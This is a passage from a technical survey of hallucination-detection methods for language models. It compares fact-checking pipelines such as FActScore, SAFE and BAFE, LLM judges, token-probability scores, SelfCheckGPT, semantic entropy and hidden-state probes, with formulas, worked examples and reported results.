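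Human annotators revised a machine-made list of facts for each biography, and others then marked each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. A biography contained 26 to 41 facts on average and cost about $4 to check. Two annotators labelled the same tenth of the data, and they agreed on 96% of facts for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web.

The scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI. The published breakdown implies that irrelevant facts lower the score just as unsupported ones do. If irrelevant facts were excluded, ChatGPT would score about 65% and PerplexityAI about 85%. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person, so roughly half of its shortfall came from irrelevant facts rather than unsupported ones.

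Min and colleagues also automated the check. Their program retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact and asks a language model whether the fact is true or false. They report an error rate below 2%, but this is the difference between the estimated and the human score for a whole model, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Random guessing gives a score of 50%, which is only 7.5 points from InstructGPT's human score, even though guessing can't tell true facts from false ones. No version came within 2 points of the human score for all three systems. A version based on the small model LLaMA was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT, 0.4 for ChatGPT and 9.9 for PerplexityAI. A version based on ChatGPT was off by 5.1, 6.8 and 0.8 points, in the same order.

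*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, keeps the same definition and assumptions. The definition also does not measure how much a model leaves out. A model that answers every request with one safe fact, such as the person's profession, would score close to 100%.

### Web search and the number of facts

Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) in 2024 to check claims on a wider range of topics. SAFE splits a response into individual claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, and discards those irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it runs up to five Google searches by default, and a language model then decides whether the results support the claim.

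The score that goes with SAFE, F1@K, also rewards an answer for containing enough facts. Let n be the number of claims in a response, S the number that the evidence supports, and K the number of supported facts that a full answer should contain. Then

precision = S ÷ n

recall = S ÷ K, but at most 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If S is zero, F1@K is zero.

Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, 15 of them supported, and a full answer should contain 30 supported facts. Precision is 15/20, or 0.75, and recall is 15/30, or 0.5. F1@30 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 ÷ 1.25, or 0.6. An answer consisting of one correct fact would have perfect precision but an F1@30 of about 0.06.

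The choice of K can matter as much as the quality of the answer. With K = 15, the same answer has perfect recall and its F1@K rises to 0.86. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had a precision of 92.8 but an F1@64 of just 73.5, because it stated fewer facts. Wei and colleagues base K on the length that people prefer, while Song and colleagues use the median number of claims in the responses to the same kind of prompt. With the second rule, adding other models to the comparison can change a model's score.

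How an answer is split into claims also affects its score. If the splitter turns five of the 15 supported claims into two claims each, the same answer now has 25 claims, 20 of them supported. Precision rises to 0.8, recall to 0.67 and F1@30 to 0.73.

Recall in this sense depends on how many facts a text includes, not on which facts they are. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but doesn't mention how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Adding a few facts about her clothes would improve its recall, even though the biography would still lack that information.

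Asking for more facts also tends to lower precision. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of different lengths. In those of about 100 words, 94.5% of the facts were correct, compared with 90.5% at about 500 words. Early errors did not appear to cause the drop. When the researchers changed a fact in the first sentence, such as a date of birth, and let the model continue, the later sentences were 91.2% correct, compared with 90.8% after an unaltered opening. They conclude that the model gives its most reliable facts first and then has to use less reliable ones.

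### Agreement and cost

Zhao and colleagues also built a checker, BAFE, which combines the two approaches. It compares each claim with a Wikipedia page first and runs a single Google search only if the page does not support the claim. They compared the three checkers on 786 facts from the FActScore biographies, using the majority verdict of three people with full access to the internet as the standard:

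| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per response | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

All three are much cheaper than the $4 Min and colleagues paid for a human check. The times are for checking claims one after another, so checking many at once would be faster.

FActScore's 70% and its reported error rate of under 2% measure different things. The 70% is the share of individual facts on which FActScore agreed with people, while the error rate is for a model's overall score, where mistakes can cancel out. The annotators also followed different rules. Min and colleagues' annotators had to mark a fact as unsupported if Wikipedia lacked it, while Zhao and colleagues' annotators could find it elsewhere. Some of FActScore's disagreements with people are therefore correct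 judgments about whether Wikipedia supports a fact.

BAFE's verdicts matched human judgments more often than SAFE's, even though BAFE ran one search per claim instead of up to five. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a Wikipedia page gives more context than the short extracts in search results, and that repeated searches mostly return the same pages. They designed BAFE themselves and tested it only on biographies, so its lead over SAFE still needs an independent test on other topics.

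### Judges that see worked examples

Large language models are now commonly used as judges to check claims against a supplied document. Tamber and colleagues compared them with smaller trained checkers on four collections of summaries. GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, had the best average balanced accuracy at 77.4%. Among the trained checkers, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck came closest at 73.5%. HHEM-2.1-Open got 67.1%, which is respectable for the smallest model in the comparison.

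Splitting the summaries into claims did not always help. HHEM's average improved slightly, from 65.8% to 67.1%, but GPT-4o did worse with claims (73.0%) than with whole summaries. Different prompts may explain part of the drop. Another likely reason is that judging each claim separately produces more verdicts, and so more chances for a false alarm.

The hardest of the four collections was FaithBench, which contains ten models' summaries of each of the 75 articles its makers picked because earlier detectors disagreed most on them. The best balanced accuracy of any judge or trained checker on FaithBench was 68.8%, from OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. For each summary, Tamber and colleagues then also gave o3-mini the other nine summaries of the same article, with the errors people had marked in them. This raised its balanced accuracy to 84.0%. It flagged 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted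 hallucinations and accepted 176 of 203 sound ones.

This method, called FaithJudge, is very useful for ranking new models on a fixed set of articles, but it cannot check a summary of this morning's news because nobody has annotated nine other summaries of it. The 84.0% accuracy also excludes summaries that the annotators considered questionable or *benign*, meaning they contain information that is true according to general knowledge but absent from the article. FaithJudge flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries. Whether those flags are mistakes depends on the definition of hallucination, so a different definition would change the accuracy.

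### Citations that lead nowhere

A citation is one of the easiest claims to check because it refers to a specific work or court decision. A program can extract the title, authors, year and case number and look them up in a catalogue. If a nearly complete database has no such entry, the citation is probably invented. Partial matches need more care, since a citation with the wrong year may still refer to a real paper, and an invented citation may combine a real author with a title that does not exist.

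In 2023, lawyers in the New York federal case *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief with citations that ChatGPT had produced. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that six of the cited decisions were bogus. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the six was real and received a reply that it was. A search in a legal database would have exposed all six.

Finding the cited work proves only that it exists. Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so a sentence with a citation was about as likely to be correct as one without. A full check therefore has to compare the sentence with the cited text, which is the same entailment problem as checking a summary.

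### True parts and a false whole

A text can be false even if every claim on the checker's list is true. Suppose the summary of the company's results read "Revenue rose 6% because some deliveries were late." A splitter might produce "Revenue rose 6%" and "Some deliveries were late". The document supports both, but the split has dropped the false claim that the late deliveries caused the rise.

Song and colleagues mention a historical claim with the same difficulty, that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreement. The impeachment is easy to verify, but the claim is about its influence, and splitting the claim further would lose that meaning. They keep such statements whole, which preserves the meaning but makes the search harder, since a web page is unlikely to contain the entire argument.

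Checking claims one at a time can also miss mixed-up identities. A biography could combine the birthplace of one footballer with the goals of another with the same name. If the checker searches the web for each claim, it may find support for all of them, even though no single person fits the biography. Checking every claim against one person's Wikipedia page would avoid this, but it would also reject true claims that appear only on other pages.

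### Missing evidence

One such claim, from the biography of Lanny Flaherty, was that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. This is true, but FActScore marked it as unsupported because Flaherty's Wikipedia page doesn't mention it. The film's own page would have confirmed it. Errors can also come from the evidence or the annotators. In a sample of 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported, Min and colleagues found one where Wikipedia contradicted itself about a film director's awards, and three where the annotators had made a mistake.

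More often, the evidence is inconclusive. Song and colleagues had people compare each of 320 claims with up to ten Google results. The results supported 176 claims (55%), contradicted nine (2.8%), and were inconclusive for the other 135. Some of those claims were too vague, such as one that a systematic review on a topic appeared in a certain journal, which didn't identify the review. For others, the results confirmed parts of the claim but not the connection between them.

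Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" category. Of these 320 claims, 45% were unsupported, about 16 times the rate of contradiction. A reader who takes 45% as the share of false claims will be badly misled. Some of the inconclusive claims are surely false too, so the share of false claims lies between the two rates, but the search results cannot show where.

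### Judges with the same blind spots

If a judge has no evidence, it has to rely on what it learned in training, much like the model it is judging. Min and colleagues tested this by asking ChatGPT whether facts were true without giving it any passages from Wikipedia:

| System that wrote the biographies | Score from people | ChatGPT without evidence | ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|---|
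| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

When ChatGPT judged biographies without evidence, it rated its own highest and PerplexityAI's lowest, although people had ranked PerplexityAI's first. This would be expected if ChatGPT tended to accept its own fabrications as true. But it overrated InstructGPT's biographies even more than its own, so part of the effect may be a general tendency to answer "true". Giving ChatGPT passages as evidence corrected the order and removed most of the overrating, but most of its remaining errors were still unsupported facts that it accepted.

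Training a model as a checker does not remove this weakness. Xu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to classify, locate and correct hallucinations, and it separated sound from hallucinated outputs with 89.1% accuracy on their own test set. GPT-4o had created the hallucinated examples by altering correct texts, so errors that arise naturally could be harder to spot. For wrongly recalled facts, the model's F1 was only 35.9% because it often labelled them as sound, which Xu and colleagues attribute mainly to gaps in its knowledge. In one of their examples, an answer lists TF-IDF, a formula for weighting words, among pretrained language models, and noticing the error requires knowledge of what TF-IDF is.

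Some evaluations use several judges from different developers. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark for answers based on documents, combines verdicts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In Tamber and colleagues' experiment with annotated examples, a Qwen model, a Llama model and GPT-4o had balanced accuracies of 73.2%, 77.5% and 79.5%, and their majority vote reached 80.7%. If the judges' mistakes had been independent and equally common for sound and hallucinated summaries, the vote would have reached about 86%. The smaller gain suggests that the three often fail on the same summaries, although uneven error rates could account for some of the difference. Adding o3-mini as a fourth judge gave 80.2%, less than o3-mini's 84.0% alone.

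## Measuring uncertainty from probabilities and repeated answers

A detector can also work without any document or web search, by measuring how uncertain a model is about its answer. The method that takes the least compute uses the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, which the model computes anyway. Another method, which takes more compute, is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Both methods assume that a model is uncertain when it fabricates, so they have trouble detecting a false answer that the model gives every time.

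### Token probabilities

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two examples to explain why improbable tokens can be a sign of fabrication. After the words "Lionel Messi is a", a language model should give "footballer" a high probability, because its training text mentions Messi so often. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, and whichever one the model picks will probably be wrong.

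The usual summary of an answer's token probabilities is its *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

where N is the number of tokens and the sum runs over the probability p of each token, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 1 means that every token was certain. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens at each step.

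Suppose a model that doesn't know a chemist's birthday writes "She was born on September 10", and each word is one token. The first four words have a probability of 0.9 each, "September" has 1/12 and "10" has 1/30. The average of −ln p is 1.05, so the perplexity is 2.9. If the sentence had ten more words, each with a probability of 0.9, the perplexity would fall to 1.6, although the birthday would be no more reliable. Scoring a sentence by its least likely token avoids this problem, because the score is −ln(1/30), or 3.4, in both cases.

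Manakul and colleagues compared the two scores on 238 passages that GPT-3 had written in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. They labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand and found 40% entirely false, 33% partly false and 27% accurate. They evaluated both scores by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly a detector's average precision as it flags more sentences. Random guessing would get 73%, the share of sentences with a false statement. The average log-probability, which ranks sentences exactly as perplexity does, got 83.2%, and the least likely token got 87.5%.

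Some commercial services return only text, so their users cannot calculate either score. Manakul and colleagues tried using the probabilities that another model, LLaMA, gave to GPT-3's sentences. The average log-probability scored only 75.4%, little better than guessing. They suggest that models write in different styles, so a common word can be improbable for one model because that model would have phrased the sentence differently.

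### Many ways to say Paris

A model's probabilities mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrate this with the question "What is the capital of France?" They measure the spread of answers by *entropy*, −Σ p ln p, which is zero if one answer is certain and highest if all are equally likely. In the first scenario, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. In the second, it answers "Paris" with 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 in both scenarios, even though the model is right 90% of the time in the second. Adding the probabilities of the two correct wordings before calculating the entropy would lower it to 0.33 in the second scenario.

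Length also distorts the comparison. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. The single token "Paris" with a probability of 0.5 is more probable than a sentence of eight tokens with 0.9 each, which has a probability of 0.43. *Length-normalised entropy* compensates by averaging over tokens before averaging over sampled answers:

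H = −(1/M) × Σ (1/N) × Σ ln p

where the outer sum runs over the M sampled answers and the inner sum over the N tokens of each. The eight-token sentence now contributes 0.11 and "Paris" contributes 0.69, so the longer answer looks far more certain.

Kuhn and colleagues note that this correction assumes uncertainty does not depend on length, and that it has little theoretical justification. In their experiments, it made a large difference on CoQA, a set of questions about passages with both short and long answers, but none on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, where nearly all answers are short. It also doesn't account for different wordings of the same answer, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" still count as separate answers.

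### The shape of uncertainty

An average or a maximum also doesn't show where in the answer the model was uncertain. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) keeps this information by treating the log-probabilities as a time series. For each token, its detector takes the log-probabilities of the chosen token and 19 leading alternatives, along with five numbers calculated from them, including the entropy of the alternatives and the change in uncertainty since the previous token. A small recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step of a sequence to the next, processes the series in both directions. The detector then averages the network's output over the 15% of tokens where that output is strongest and converts the result into a probability that the answer is hallucinated.

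Shapiro and colleagues trained the detector on about 60,000 labelled responses from chat, question answering, summarization and data-to-text writing. They tested it on these tasks and six others, including mathematics and code. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 values for finding hallucinated answers and for finding sound ones. The version for Llama 3.1 8B reached 67.0%, compared with 64.0% for the smaller version of LettuceDetect, which has about 30 times as many parameters as the detector. Perplexity scored 34.0%, hardly better than the 32.7% from putting every answer in the same class. Using the full series clearly helped, because the best classifier given only averages and similar summaries of the same numbers reached 43.0%.

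The labelled responses in these tests came from many sources, and the researchers ran the finished texts through Llama to obtain the probabilities. The score therefore mostly shows whether a text is improbable for Llama in ways associated with hallucination, rather than how uncertain a model was about its own answer. This is still useful for checking text from a closed model. The detector did badly on code, scoring 47.7%, compared with 66.7% for a simple average of the alternatives' entropy.

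Each model needs its own detector. When Shapiro and colleagues applied the Llama detector to probabilities from a Qwen model, its score dropped from 67.0% to 54.0%, close to the 50.7% achieved by guessing randomly in proportion to the two classes. Training a new detector takes only minutes on one graphics processor but requires labelled answers.

### Comparing a passage with further samples

SelfCheckGPT, a method by Manakul and colleagues, has the model respond to the same prompt again, usually 20 times, and compares each sentence of the original response with the new responses. Most of the new responses should agree with a fact the model has learned, but they will often contradict a claim it made up. The method needs neither probabilities nor labels.

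One version uses an entailment classifier. For every sample, it takes the sample as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis, and calculates

contradiction score = P(contradiction) ÷ (P(contradiction) + P(entailment))

The sentence's score is the average of its contradiction scores over all samples. Suppose the original passage says that a woman was a chemist and that she was born on September 10. Four further samples all describe her as a chemist, with contradiction scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.05, so the first claim scores 0.03. Three of the samples give other birthdays and one repeats September 10, with scores of 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.04. The birthday claim therefore scores 0.73 and is the one to check.

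Manakul and colleagues tested four other ways to compare the texts. One measures sentence similarity with BERTScore, which compares word vectors. Another turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions and checks whether the samples lead to the same answers as the original. A third finds the word in the sentence that is rarest across all the responses. The last asks ChatGPT whether each sample supports the sentence, and counts "no" as 1 and "yes" as 0.

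| Method | Finding false sentences | Correlation with human scores for whole passages |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0% | – |
| Average log-probability | 83.2% | 0.57 |
| Least likely token | 87.5% | 0.58 |
| Samples, BERTScore | 82.0% | 0.58 |
| Samples, multiple-choice questions | 84.3% | 0.61 |
| Samples, rarest word | 85.6% | 0.65 |
| Samples, entailment classifier | 92.5% | 0.74 |
| Samples, ChatGPT as judge | 93.4% | 0.78 |

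The scores in the middle column are high partly because GPT-3 had invented some passages from beginning to end, and these are comparatively easy to spot. In a harder test, the researchers left out such passages and looked only for entirely false sentences in the others. ChatGPT as judge then scored 53.2% and the entailment classifier 45.2%, compared with 38.9% for the average log-probability and 29.7% for guessing. Repeated sampling still helped, but many of the flagged sentences were not entirely false.

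Agreement with further samples is also a weaker test than agreement with real evidence. When ChatGPT checked the sentences against the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article instead of further samples, the correlation with human scores rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

A true fact can also look like a fabrication if the samples rarely mention it. The entailment formula excludes the probability that a sample is neutral. If a sample doesn't mention a birthday, the classifier might give 0.96 to neutral, 0.03 to contradiction and 0.01 to entailment, and the contradiction score would be 0.75. The ChatGPT version checks whether the sample supports the sentence, so every sample that omits a detail counts against it.

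### Grouping answers by meaning

For short answers to a question, Kuhn and colleagues proposed *semantic entropy*, which solves the Paris problem by calculating the entropy over meanings instead of wordings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the 2024 *Nature* paper by Farquhar and colleagues, develops the method further. It works as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten, changing only the random seed.
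2. Group them by meaning. The first answer starts a cluster. Each later answer joins an existing cluster if it and the first member of that cluster entail each other, and otherwise starts a new one.
3. Estimate the probability of each cluster by adding up the probabilities of its answers, then rescale so that the clusters sum to 1. If the model's probabilities are not available, use the share of the answers in each cluster.
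4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ P ln P, over the clusters.

The entailment has to hold in both directions. "Paris is the capital and largest city of France" entails "Paris is the capital of France", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first, so they differ in meaning. The classifier also needs the question as context. The word "Paris" isn't a statement on its own, but as an answer to the question about the capital it means the same as "Paris is the capital of France".

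In the sotorasib example, suppose that six of ten answers name KRAS G12C, the correct target, three name KRAS G12D, and one names a different protein altogether. Using the share of answers in each cluster, the semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A *nat* is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. If all ten answers had different meanings, the entropy would be 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples.

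Now suppose that all ten answers name KRAS G12D, the wrong target. They form one cluster with a probability of 1, and since ln 1 is zero, the semantic entropy is 0 nats. Ten correct answers would give the same value. A user who trusts answers with low entropy would accept this wrong answer, but in the first case would distrust an answer that is right six times out of ten. Semantic entropy measures how much the model's answers agree in meaning, not whether they are correct.

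Mistakes in the grouping can also make the measured uncertainty too high. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate clusters and flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation. Whether the difference matters depends on what the user needs to know, which the algorithm cannot take into account.

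### Results of the *Nature* study

Kuhn and colleagues first tested semantic entropy on OPT, a model with 30 billion parameters. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the clusters worked nearly as well on TriviaQA, at 0.79, but reached 0.66 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, ten samples fell into 3.9 clusters on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

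The *Nature* study covered six models: three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral 7B Instruct. The questions came from five datasets:

- TriviaQA, with trivia questions
- SQuAD, with questions about Wikipedia passages
- BioASQ, with questions from the life sciences
- NQ-Open, with questions that people had typed into Google
- SVAMP, with elementary-school word problems in mathematics

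The researchers withheld the passages that come with some of these questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. Asking the model whether its own answer was true and using the probability of "True" scored 0.698, and a simple probe trained on hidden states scored 0.687. The probe did worse on questions from datasets it had not been trained on, whereas semantic entropy needs no training.

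These models are now several generations old, so the figures are more useful for comparing the methods of the time than for estimating how well semantic entropy would work on a current model. Within the study, semantic entropy scored consistently, between 0.78 and 0.81, across model families and sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. But asking the model about its own answer worked better in larger models, and the researchers expected that it might catch up in more capable ones.

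Farquhar and colleagues say the method targets only confabulations, not errors that a model makes consistently. But the AUROC of 0.790 measures how well it detects all wrong answers, so they treat it as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. Because the method outperformed the others, they conclude that confabulations made up a large share of the errors.

Semantic entropy can also be adapted to biographies, where a resampled sentence may be about something else, such as the person's family instead of their job. A language model first splits the biography into claims, then writes six questions for each claim that the claim could answer. GPT-4 then answers every question three times. A claim's score is the average semantic entropy over its six questions, with the original claim included among the answers. In 21 biographies by GPT-4, which contained 150 claims and 45 errors, this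 method detected the errors better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

### The wrong answer every time

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a problem repeated errors are. They took each model's most likely answer to a question and drew 15 more samples. They called a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and an *inconsistent error* otherwise.

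This definition is strict, since a model that gives the same wrong answer with a probability of 95% will repeat it in all 15 further samples only 46% of the time. The result also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that makes improbable tokens more likely when it is raised. Tan and colleagues used a fairly low temperature of 0.5, the value that had worked best for Kuhn and colleagues. At a higher temperature, fewer errors would probably have counted as self-consistent.

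Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors made by the larger models in these families. Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training may be responsible, but the study does not establish the cause.

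They then tested detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, separately for the two kinds of error. The table gives the range of AUROC values over the four models and two datasets, TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ:

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average log-probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
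| Model's judgment of its own answer | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy fails largely by definition, because errors that every sample repeats have an entropy of about zero, and no detector that measures variation could pick them out. An AUROC below 0.5 is possible because some correct answers vary. If all the errors and 80% of the correct answers scored zero, ties would count as half and the AUROC would be 0.4.

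The results in the other rows are more informative, because those detectors don't compare samples. Average log-probability is also of little help in detecting repeated errors, which tend to have high token probabilities. Probes detected these errors best, but less well than they detected other errors. When the researchers trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on the other, the AUROC for self-consistent errors dropped to between 0.69 and 0.79.

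### Ghosts and flickering answers

In *The Detectability Gap* (September 2026), Darshan and colleagues examined whether repeated errors are harder to detect even for methods that don't rely on agreement between answers. They sampled three answers per question and called a question hallucinated if none contained the correct answer. They called the hallucination a *ghost* if at least two answers agreed and *flickering* if all three differed. For example, one model answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, although he plays football. When asked who composed "The Mission", it answered "various", "James Horner" and "The Doors", but the correct answer is Ennio Morricone.

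Two matching answers out of three are enough to count as a ghost, so the term covers many more errors than Tan and colleagues' definition. It also covers some answers that are not hallucinations in the usual sense. For example, one ghost listed for Llama is a question about St George's Cathedral. The model replied three times that there are several such cathedrals and that it could not determine which one was meant. Darshan and colleagues report that repeated abstentions were rare in two of their models but give no figure for Llama.

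In the first test, disagreement among the three answers separated flickering hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, compared with 0.34 to 0.55 for ghosts. Darshan and colleagues warn that this comparison is circular, because they used agreement between answers both to define the two groups and to detect them. To reduce the problem, they kept the groups fixed and measured how much the full responses differed, first in their words and then in their sentence vectors. The gap between the groups shrank but remained in all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets, at 0.13 to 0.29 for words and 0.08 to 0.26 for vectors.

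These measures still used the same three responses that had defined the groups. For one model, the researchers therefore sampled 18 answers to each of 150 questions, using half of the answers to define the groups and the other half to test detection. The gap was clear on TriviaQA and smaller on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On PopQA, which asks about entities of varying popularity, the gap for sentence vectors was close to zero, at 0.02.

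The strictest test used two text diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. These models start with a row of masked positions and fill them in over many steps, 128 in this study, whereas most language models write from left to right. A detector can therefore follow how a single answer takes shape. The researchers recorded when each token of the answer became fixed, how confident the model was beforehand and how abruptly its confidence changed. A simple classifier used these measurements from individual answers, without information about whether the answers agreed.

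Its AUROC for ghosts was between 0.60 and 0.79, well above guessing, so Darshan and colleagues conclude that ghosts are harder to detect but still detectable. For LLaDA, AUROC was still 0.09 to 0.12 higher for flickering hallucinations than for ghosts on all three datasets, and these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Dream showed gaps in the same direction, but only the one on PopQA was statistically significant, so LLaDA provides most of the evidence from diffusion models.

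LLaDA's average confidence did not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, although the process by which it reached an answer did. On TriviaQA, average confidence was 0.951 for correct answers and 0.950 for wrong ones. Its AUROC for finding errors was about 0.50 on all three datasets, so a confidence threshold would have filtered out errors about as well as random guessing.

The prevalence of ghosts depends on the model and on the test for whether two answers agree. With the researchers' method, which counts shared words, ghosts made up 59% to 77% of the hallucinations of LLaDA, Qwen and Llama, but only 16% to 30% of Dream's. When they required the answers to entail each other, the figures were 20% to 56% for the first three models and 7% to 20% for Dream. No one of these figures should therefore be quoted as the share of hallucinations that sampling misses.

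### Asking a second model

Many repeated errors are specific to one model, so a second model may help detect them. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Darshan and colleagues had LLaDA and Dream answer the same 600 questions. Asked for Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers. LLaDA repeated the same wrong answer on 275 questions. Of these, Dream also repeated a wrong answer on 67, varied its answers on 181, and answered only 27 correctly. A second model can therefore help cast doubt on an answer even when it can't correct it.

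The most direct way to use a second model is to sample answers from both and measure how well they agree. According to Tan and colleagues, existing methods of this kind need 10 to 20 extra answers per question. They propose something cheaper, a cross-model probe. The second model processes the question and the first model's answer once, without writing anything, and a probe on its hidden states gives the answer a score. The final score is

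(1 − λ) × score from the first model's probe + λ × score from the second model's probe

where λ is the weight between 0 and 1 that works best on a separate set of questions. With probes trained and tested on the same dataset, this raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

Some of this gain comes from using a larger model, not just a different one. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the SciQ questions, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding the smaller Llama 3.2 3B raised it to 0.845, although Llama's probe alone scored only 0.813, which suggests that the two models' hidden states contain different evidence. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best λ was 1, so the score of 0.869 came entirely from the larger model's probe. The first model's hidden states were not needed in that case, so the same approach could in principle check answers from a closed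 commercial model.

Tan and colleagues tested mainly Qwen and Llama models on two sets of short factual questions, so the low overlap of 9.6% may not hold for other pairs of models or for popular myths.

### The cost of sampling

Repeated sampling multiplies the computation needed for each answer. In the GPT-3 experiment, SelfCheckGPT generated 20 further passages of about 185 tokens for each one it checked. It then compared each of the original passage's roughly eight sentences with each new passage. That made about 160 comparisons, and in the most accurate version each was a separate request to ChatGPT. The biographies in the *Nature* study required 18 new answers for each claim, or 2,700 for the 150 claims. Running the samples in parallel reduces the waiting time but not the computation.

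A few samples often give most of the benefit of a larger number. With four samples instead of 20, the correlation between SelfCheckGPT's scores and human scores fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. For semantic entropy, grouping the answers takes little computation compared with generating them, because the entailment model can be much smaller than the model under test and each new answer has to be compared with only one member of each cluster.

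HALT avoids extra answers altogether. Shapiro and colleagues compared it with the two sampling methods on answers that Llama 3.1 8B had generated itself, although they took the figures for the other methods from a different paper:

| Detector | CoQA (questions about a passage) | SQuAD (questions about a passage) | XSUM (news summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment classifier | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
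| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| HALT | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

Measured by AUROC, the method that needed the least computation was the best by a wide margin on SQuAD and the worst on CoQA, even though both datasets ask questions about a passage. These results don't show a simple trade-off between computation and accuracy, so anyone choosing a method would have to test the options on answers from their own model and task. Another way to reduce sampling is to train a probe that predicts semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer.

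## Reading hidden states for signs of fabrication

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a text from the hidden states a model computed while reading or writing it. To detect hallucinations, researchers train the probe on answers they have labelled as right or wrong. Once trained, it needs no documents, web search or further samples, and it adds very little computation to each answer. Probes are good at ranking answers to questions that resemble their training questions, but often much worse on other topics and tasks. They have also started a debate about whether a model in some sense knows when its answer is wrong.

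### How to build a probe

Building a probe takes four steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers, have the model answer each one, and label the answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.
2. Choose a layer and a token, and record the hidden state h at that point for every answer.
3. Fit a classifier that turns h into the probability p that the answer is wrong.
4. Test the classifier on questions that were not in its training data.

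The simplest classifier is logistic regression:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here w contains one weight for each number in the hidden state, w·h is the sum of the numbers multiplied by their weights, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average of

loss = −(y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p))

over all training answers, where y is the label.

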